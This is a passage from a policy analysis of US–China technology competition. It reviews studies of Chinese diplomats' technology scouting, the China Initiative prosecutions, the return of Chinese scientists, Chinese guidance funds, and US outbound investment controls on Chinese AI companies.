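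Fedasiuk and colleagues collected every report in the bulletin from 2015 to 2020 and found 642 projects from 335 companies, universities and other sources in 37 countries. Just over a quarter mentioned AI or machine learning. Russia supplied 112 of the projects and the United States 77. More than 70 percent came from NATO members and other formal US allies. That share must include the United States, but the allies supplied well over half even without it. This supports the study's main recommendation that Washington coordinate its response with them.

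The claim that the diplomats are "largely successful" is much weaker. The researchers picked 30 of the companies at random and found that 14 had partnered with a Chinese firm or "otherwise exposed" their intellectual property. Eight had not, and there was too little information about the other eight.

Some of the 14 cases are very doubtful. In one, a software developer left the British company Tribosonics for an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. In another, an Austrian company had shown an aircraft concept in Shanghai more than three years before the diplomats' report on it. GREENCOMM, a South Korean maker of home electronics, was included for attending a conference on Green Computing and Communications, possibly because someone matched the names. A Chinese company bought Norway's Goodtech, but five days before the diplomats filed their recommendation. News of a deal or investment with a Chinese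 partner followed the report in only six of the 14 cases. Even those six may not be the diplomats' doing, because the researchers didn't check how often similar companies outside the bulletin made deals in China.

The study also links the diplomats to the pressure that foreign companies often face to share technology in return for access to the Chinese market. Its example is the Houston consulate's report on Carmell Therapeutics, an American biotechnology company. Under the reported plan, a joint venture would own all of Carmell's intellectual property in China. But according to the report, Carmell wanted both the venture and a $20 million investment. This is evidence that diplomats act as brokers, but it does not show that they coerced anyone.

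### The China Initiative and its failed cases

In 2020, Weinstein and Fedasiuk held a series of online events for researchers overseas. According to CSET, they called for disclosure of funding, risk assessments and limits on access to sensitive research. On a panel described in CSET's *Legal, Illegal and Extralegal*, Weinstein proposed risk assessments that would also support researchers and promote collaboration that benefits the United States. She did not conclude from the research on talent programs that the United States should prosecute more scientists, and her article with Riikonen had called the China Initiative counterproductive.

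The Initiative's record gave her good grounds. CSET's *The China Initiative Is Over. Now What?* describes the prosecutions of Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, which seriously damaged their careers before ending in dismissal or acquittal. Such police work also frightens people who are never charged. *It won't take long until it's my turn* (Tong, 2025) recounts how officers arrested Chen at home in front of his wife and daughter. Prosecutors dropped the whole case a year later.

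Representative Ted Lieu said the cases against professors "had nothing to do with spying" and were racial profiling (Lynch, Raymond and Lee, 2022). Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, conceded only that grouping cases by country had helped create a "harmful perception" of bias (Inkstick, *An Elegy for the Justice Department's China Initiative*). In February 2022 the department dropped the name "China Initiative" and set a higher bar for prosecuting academics (Ambrose, 2022, *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security*). It kept Chinese espionage a high priority. This was close to what Kania and McReynolds had wanted in *The Biden Administration Should Review and Rebuild the Trump Administration's China Initiative* (2021). They objected to the poor cases but still saw a need for a program against economic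 espionage.

The Initiative may even have helped Chinese recruiters. Departures of US-based scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 percent after it began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to research by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and others that McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong cite in *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining*. The pandemic and the growth of Chinese research budgets fell in the same years, so the Initiative may not explain the whole increase. When members of Congress proposed reviving it in July 2025, more than 1,000 academics signed a letter arguing that it had served Chinese recruitment "better than any 'talent program' they ever implemented".

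### Research rules after the prosecutions

The United States now relies more on conditions attached to research money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies*, federally funded researchers must disclose outside support and are barred from certain foreign talent programs, and some must take security training. Disclosure rules directly address the most common problem, hidden second jobs, without requiring a prosecutor to prove that anyone passed on a secret, but they will not stop a scientist who is willing to lie.

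The Defense Department also keeps a list of foreign institutions, the 1286 list, and has warned researchers that working with anyone affiliated with them may harm their chances of federal funding. According to the risk-data company Kharon, the list at first consisted largely of institutions close to the Chinese arms industry, such as the Seven Sons, but has since grown to include more civilian universities.

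Congressional investigators want to go further. *From Ph.D. to PLA*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls for stricter visa screening to keep Chinese students away from sensitive research. The committee's *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025, identified more than 700 publications that had Defense Department support and a partner tied to China's defense research base. A joint publication proves that people worked together, but it is weak evidence of a leak because its contents are public. The researchers may still have shared more in the laboratory than they published.

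US rules limit what technical knowledge an American institution may share with a foreign national, even inside the country, but have long exempted basic and applied research done openly. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) warns that recent government actions may narrow this exemption for projects or collaborators that seem risky.

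### Who returns to China

CSET's work suggests that most Chinese scientists want to stay in America, which would make all these rules matter less. Fedasiuk and Weinstein cited a CSET finding that nearly 90 percent of Chinese AI graduates were still in the United States five years after graduating. Zwetsloot reported that around 90 percent of Chinese students with American AI doctorates stayed, with no decline from 2014 to 2018.

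High stay rates weaken the case for treating Chinese students as future employees of the PLA, but scientists who stay can still share know-how with China from the United States. A restriction broad enough to prevent this would also drive away people who would otherwise stay and contribute to American research. Zwetsloot warned against such restrictions for this reason, and the Quincy Institute makes a similar argument, citing Chinese researchers' contributions to American laboratories and graduate programs. Three years later, Daniels (2023), in *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem*, advised Washington to retain foreign talent and consider raising the per-country limits on employment-based green cards.

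Zwetsloot also assessed whether the Thousand Talents Plan had attracted strong scientists. The plan recruited more than three times its original target, but its branch for non-Chinese experts enrolled only 390 people in ten years. Earlier studies suggested that many of the most talented Chinese researchers still preferred to stay abroad, though Zwetsloot cautioned that the data on quality were sparse and several years old. In surveys, many returnees had not heard of the government's programs and had come back for family or career reasons. Recruitment totals therefore probably overstate the programs' effect, since some recruits would have returned anyway.

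The Thousand Talents Plan has at least nominally ended, but China still recruits researchers for commercial technology companies through a program called Qiming. A recruiter told McCarthy and colleagues that Qiming held an extra round in the summer of 2025 for candidates from the United States and Europe. Beijing also announced a new visa for young scientists and engineers. Wuhan University offered to match national grants of up to 3 million yuan (more than $400,000), with the best terms going to people in fields such as robotics and AI.

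McCarthy and colleagues counted at least 85 scientists who had left American institutions for full-time posts in China since the start of 2024, over half of them in 2025. More than half a dozen were AI experts. Proposed cuts to American research budgets and stricter treatment of foreign researchers may have led some of them to leave, but others had planned their moves before Donald Trump returned to office.

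Eighty-five is a small number compared with the thousands of Chinese scientists working in the United States, though losing a few leaders in a field can matter more than losing many recent graduates. In 2023, when officials last collected the figures, over 83 percent of the Chinese citizens who had earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were living in the United States. That is lower than the 90 percent for AI, but it covers many more fields, so the difference does not indicate a decline. The 2023 figure also predates the departures of 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show whether more scientists will follow.

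## Investment in Chinese AI companies

Chinese AI companies raise most of their money in China, some of it from state prizes and subsidies. The start-up iDeepWise won a 2018 competition run by a public-private industry alliance and received about $75,000 in cash and $3 million in research subsidies, according to CSET's *In & Out of China*. Far larger sums pass through government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds meant to draw private money into industries the government favors.

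### How guidance funds raise and spend money

According to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a guidance fund starts when a central, provincial or local agency sets a fundraising target. The agency usually plans to pay 20 to 30 percent from its own budget and raise the rest, known as "social capital", from other investors. To attract them, it may give up some of its own returns or agree to cover their losses. A manager, either a state body or a hired professional firm, then invests the money in companies directly or through smaller funds.

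Much of the money called "social capital" comes from state-owned companies and banks rather than private investors. In four Shandong funds, the provincial government and its companies supplied about 81 percent of the money. The first phase of the national chip fund had no private investors.

By early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). By 2022, according to CSET, 2,107 funds had raised 6.51 trillion yuan, or 51 percent of a planned 12.84 trillion. Even the sums raised may overstate the amount of new money, because some guidance funds invest in others and the totals could count the same yuan twice. The totals also cover every favored industry, not only AI.

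These figures come from Zero2IPO, a Chinese market research firm. A later academic study, *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, uses the same firm's database and describes it as widely acknowledged to be the most comprehensive. That is a reason to trust the figures, but the study can't be used to check the totals independently because it draws on the same data.

Luong and colleagues read hundreds of Chinese audits, official statements, interviews and press reports to assess how the funds perform, and found a lot of waste. In a 2018 spot check, national auditors found that one in six provincial venture capital guidance funds had never made an outside investment. Many regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. In Dalian, 11 of the 15 projects that one sub-fund backed fell short of expectations. Officials were also wary of losing public money, so only about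 a quarter of guidance fund investments went to companies at the seed or start-up stage.

Luong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the funds were "unquestionably helping mobilize money" for new businesses and technologies. In the city of Weifang, for example, Shengrui Transmission had developed an eight-speed automatic transmission but could not afford to mass-produce it. To pay for a production line, the city created a fund that supplied 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million yuan in debt. This account comes from the head of the city's finance bureau, who had good reason to praise the fund, and it does not show whether a bank would have lent the money anyway.

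The comparison with older subsidy policies is more persuasive. Officials who hand out subsidies choose which companies get the money and lose nothing if they choose badly. A professional fund manager with outside investors has more reason to be careful, at least when those investors are not themselves state companies.

### What the $40.2 billion counts

*U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (Weinstein and Luong, 2023) is the main CSET study of American investment. It uses Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding, to identify Chinese AI companies and those who invested in them from 2015 to 2021. The results may therefore omit companies that Crunchbase missed or described poorly.

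CSET counted 2,299 investment deals in Chinese AI companies. A total of 167 American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which was 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

The $40.2 billion is the full value of funding rounds that included American investors, so Americans invested less than that. Crunchbase lists the investors in a round and the total raised, but not how much each investor paid. If two Chinese funds put $90 million into a Beijing start-up and a Californian firm put in $10 million, the full $100 million would count toward the $40.2 billion.

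Weinstein and Luong stated that they did not know how much of the money came from US investors. The Center for a New American Security's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) made a less careful claim, that 243 US investors had funded 474 Chinese AI companies "with $40.29 billion" from 2015 to 2023. That figure is almost certainly also a total for whole funding rounds, including money from non-US investors.

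The American deals were also larger, averaging about $100 million compared with about $37 million for the rest, so they made up 17 percent of all deals but 37 percent of the money. Yet 91 percent of them were at venture capital stages, which include the angel and seed rounds that start-ups raise first. Angel and seed rounds rarely come near $100 million, so a small number of much bigger deals probably account for most of the $40.2 billion.

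About three-quarters of all the deals in the study had only Chinese investors, as did 92 percent of the 1,898 deals without an American investor. The South China Morning Post reported that the investment arms of two American chipmakers took part, Qualcomm Ventures in 13 deals and Intel Capital in 11, though CSET later updated the study after Qualcomm supplied new information.

### Military links and help beyond money

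Crunchbase is a poor guide to military ties because it records a company's investors but not its customers. The study did find that the American firm GSR Ventures had invested in a Chinese AI company alongside iFlytek after the U.S. government put iFlytek on the Entity List. That does not show that GSR Ventures funded the PLA.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that five venture firms, GSR, GGV, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International, had invested about $154 million in AI companies that supported the PLA or its contractors, according to Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms*. That is less than half a percent of the $40.2 billion total for whole funding rounds. The committee examined only a few firms, so the true amount could be much larger, but the gap shows that the value of whole rounds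 is a misleading measure of American support for the Chinese military.

The 2021 purchasing study had already named two PLA suppliers backed by Sequoia Capital, a Californian venture firm. They were EverSec, a cybersecurity company, and 4Paradigm, the supplier of the Ground Force's decision-making model. These cases show that a company with a well-known American backer could win Chinese military work. They do not show that Sequoia's money paid for the military products, that Sequoia knew about the contracts, or that the companies would have failed without its money. Sequoia also had a Chinese arm, so it is unclear how much of the money was American. It announced in June 2023 that it would split from that arm, according to Clark in *GGV’s ByteDance Sale Won’t Solve Its China Dilemma*.

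Weinstein and Luong were at least as concerned about investors' non-financial help as about their money. Venture capitalists coach founders and introduce them to customers, partners and other investors. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* explains that a well-known backer also gives a start-up credibility, which helps it raise more money. Export controls don't cover most of this help. Daniels adds that American investors benefit too, by learning about Chinese companies and their products. Crunchbase doesn't record coaching or introductions, so it is much harder to show that they made a difference than that a deal took place.

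### Narrow screening or tougher limits

Weinstein and Luong advised the US government to proceed cautiously and to understand American support for Chinese AI companies before restricting it. They wanted clear objectives for any outbound investment screening, which would require investors to report some foreign deals or avoid them. Their best-supported recommendation was a pilot program to collect data, since nobody knew how much Americans had invested.

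The study was more supportive of measures against particular companies. It recommended blocking investment in firms on the Entity List and extending the Treasury's list of military-industrial companies to privately held ones. The Treasury list bars Americans only from trading public securities, so it had little effect on venture capital, which accounted for nearly all the deals in the study.

Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2022), a scholar of investment policy, had given the Senate Banking Committee similar advice. She said the existing data were too limited to judge the security risk of individual deals, and favored a notification requirement to find out how big the problem was. In *Statement for the Record*, Bauerle Danzman (2024) called for narrow limits on particular sectors, supplemented by company lists. She also wanted the Treasury to use a test of intangible benefits to decide which investments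 to cover.

Others thought this too timid. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) argued that investment in critical Chinese sectors undercut US policy. CNAS (2024) told Congress that an executive order was not a good long-term basis for the controls, which needed their own law. The committee's argument has some force, since it makes little sense to deny a company advanced chips while helping it raise money and find partners. But it applies much better to companies with known military ties than to every Chinese business that uses AI.

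### From executive order to proposed ban

President Biden signed an executive order on outbound investment in August 2023, six months after the CSET study. The order covered AI, semiconductors and quantum technology in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. According to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), it cited the intangible benefits that often come with American investment. The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They ban investment in companies developing AI systems that are meant for certain uses or trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and require investors to report some other AI deals.

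The program received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, or about five a month. Weinstein and Luong had found AI deals with American investors at the same rate. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the notifications also cover semiconductors and leave out banned deals, so they can't be used to measure a decline in such deals.

Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act changed nothing immediately but required new regulations, as HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains. The Treasury proposed them on 22 October 2026. They would extend the program to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and cover biotechnology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. They would apply only to investments above $50,000 and exclude many financial investments, including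 stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes the biggest change for AI in the Treasury's proposal, a flat ban on investing in covered companies that develop any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". The definition includes agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is changing too fast for any one benchmark to identify advanced models.

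The proposal would also make it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving its headquarters. After Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, moved to Singapore, the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment in it by the American firm Benchmark Capital. The new definition would be based on where a company does most of its business and whether Chinese persons can direct its management.

Some of this resembles what Weinstein and Luong recommended. A deal that investors would otherwise only have to report becomes illegal if the target is on the Entity List or the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. But the flat ban goes well beyond their advice. It applies equally to makers of warehouse robots and suppliers of military software, and it would end most of the AI notifications that have begun to give the US government the data Weinstein and Luong asked for. Comments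 are due on 7 December 2026, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

### Who replaced the American investors

American investors were pulling back from China before any of these rules existed. US venture capital and private equity firms raised no new China-focused funds in 2022, according to The Wire China. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the share of Chinese venture deal value involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. This figure covers all foreign investors and all industries, and probably counts the full value of rounds that included them, but such a large drop is probably real. ChinaTalk attributes the decline to tensions between the two countries and says the 2023 order accelerated it.

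In *Outbound Investment Controls*, Schneider and Hauser (2023) asked how much Chinese firms in sensitive sectors needed American venture capital. The leading AI companies now appear able to replace it. WireScreen (2026), a firm that traces Chinese corporate ownership, reports that Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups known as China's AI tigers, and Alibaba in three. It also traced 18.1 percent of the ownership of the Beijing company of Moonshot, a leading AI laboratory, to 18 government bodies. Tencent and Alibaba, whose money is now replacing some American investment, themselves grew partly on foreign venture capital.

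New start-ups may be harder to help. Tng and George (2026) found in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* that AI's share of Chinese venture investment is growing, but the money is going into fewer, larger and later-stage deals. Guidance funds have also tended to avoid young companies. If American investors' early backing and advice mattered as much as Weinstein and Luong suspected, losing that support could hurt companies that are still unknown. This would harm China but be very hard to observe.

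Investors from other countries could also step in. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching rules, partly out of concern that the American rules would create an unlevel playing field.

### From tracing capital to tracing adoption

In 2023, Luong, Channing Lee and Margarita Konaev studied Chinese AI investment in Southeast Asia. The region's AI companies raised $7.3 billion in 648 deals from 2010 to 2021. American investors were more active there than Chinese ones, so much of the money probably had nothing to do with Beijing, although Daniels presents it as a response to Beijing's encouragement of investment in the region. Chinese investment was growing from a low level, and China's large technology companies were also building commercial ties, mainly in Singapore.

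In *Two Loops* (March 2026), Luong turned from who pays for Chinese AI to who uses it. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model works, so anyone can download and adapt them. Luong found more than 100,000 models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Low prices are part of the appeal. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on a combined index of benchmarks.

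The Chinese state supports AI companies partly through subsidies, which a study of investment rounds would not capture. Three provincial-level governments have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the state subsidizes customers' use of AI models.

Adoption is also hard to measure. One developer can upload dozens of adapted models that nobody uses, and a factory can run a Chinese model every day without leaving a public trace. Luong's count is therefore good evidence that developers like to build on Qwen, but weaker evidence of how much the wider economy depends on it. Outbound investment rules do not cover support through adoption either, since an American company can adopt a Chinese model without buying a share in its developer.
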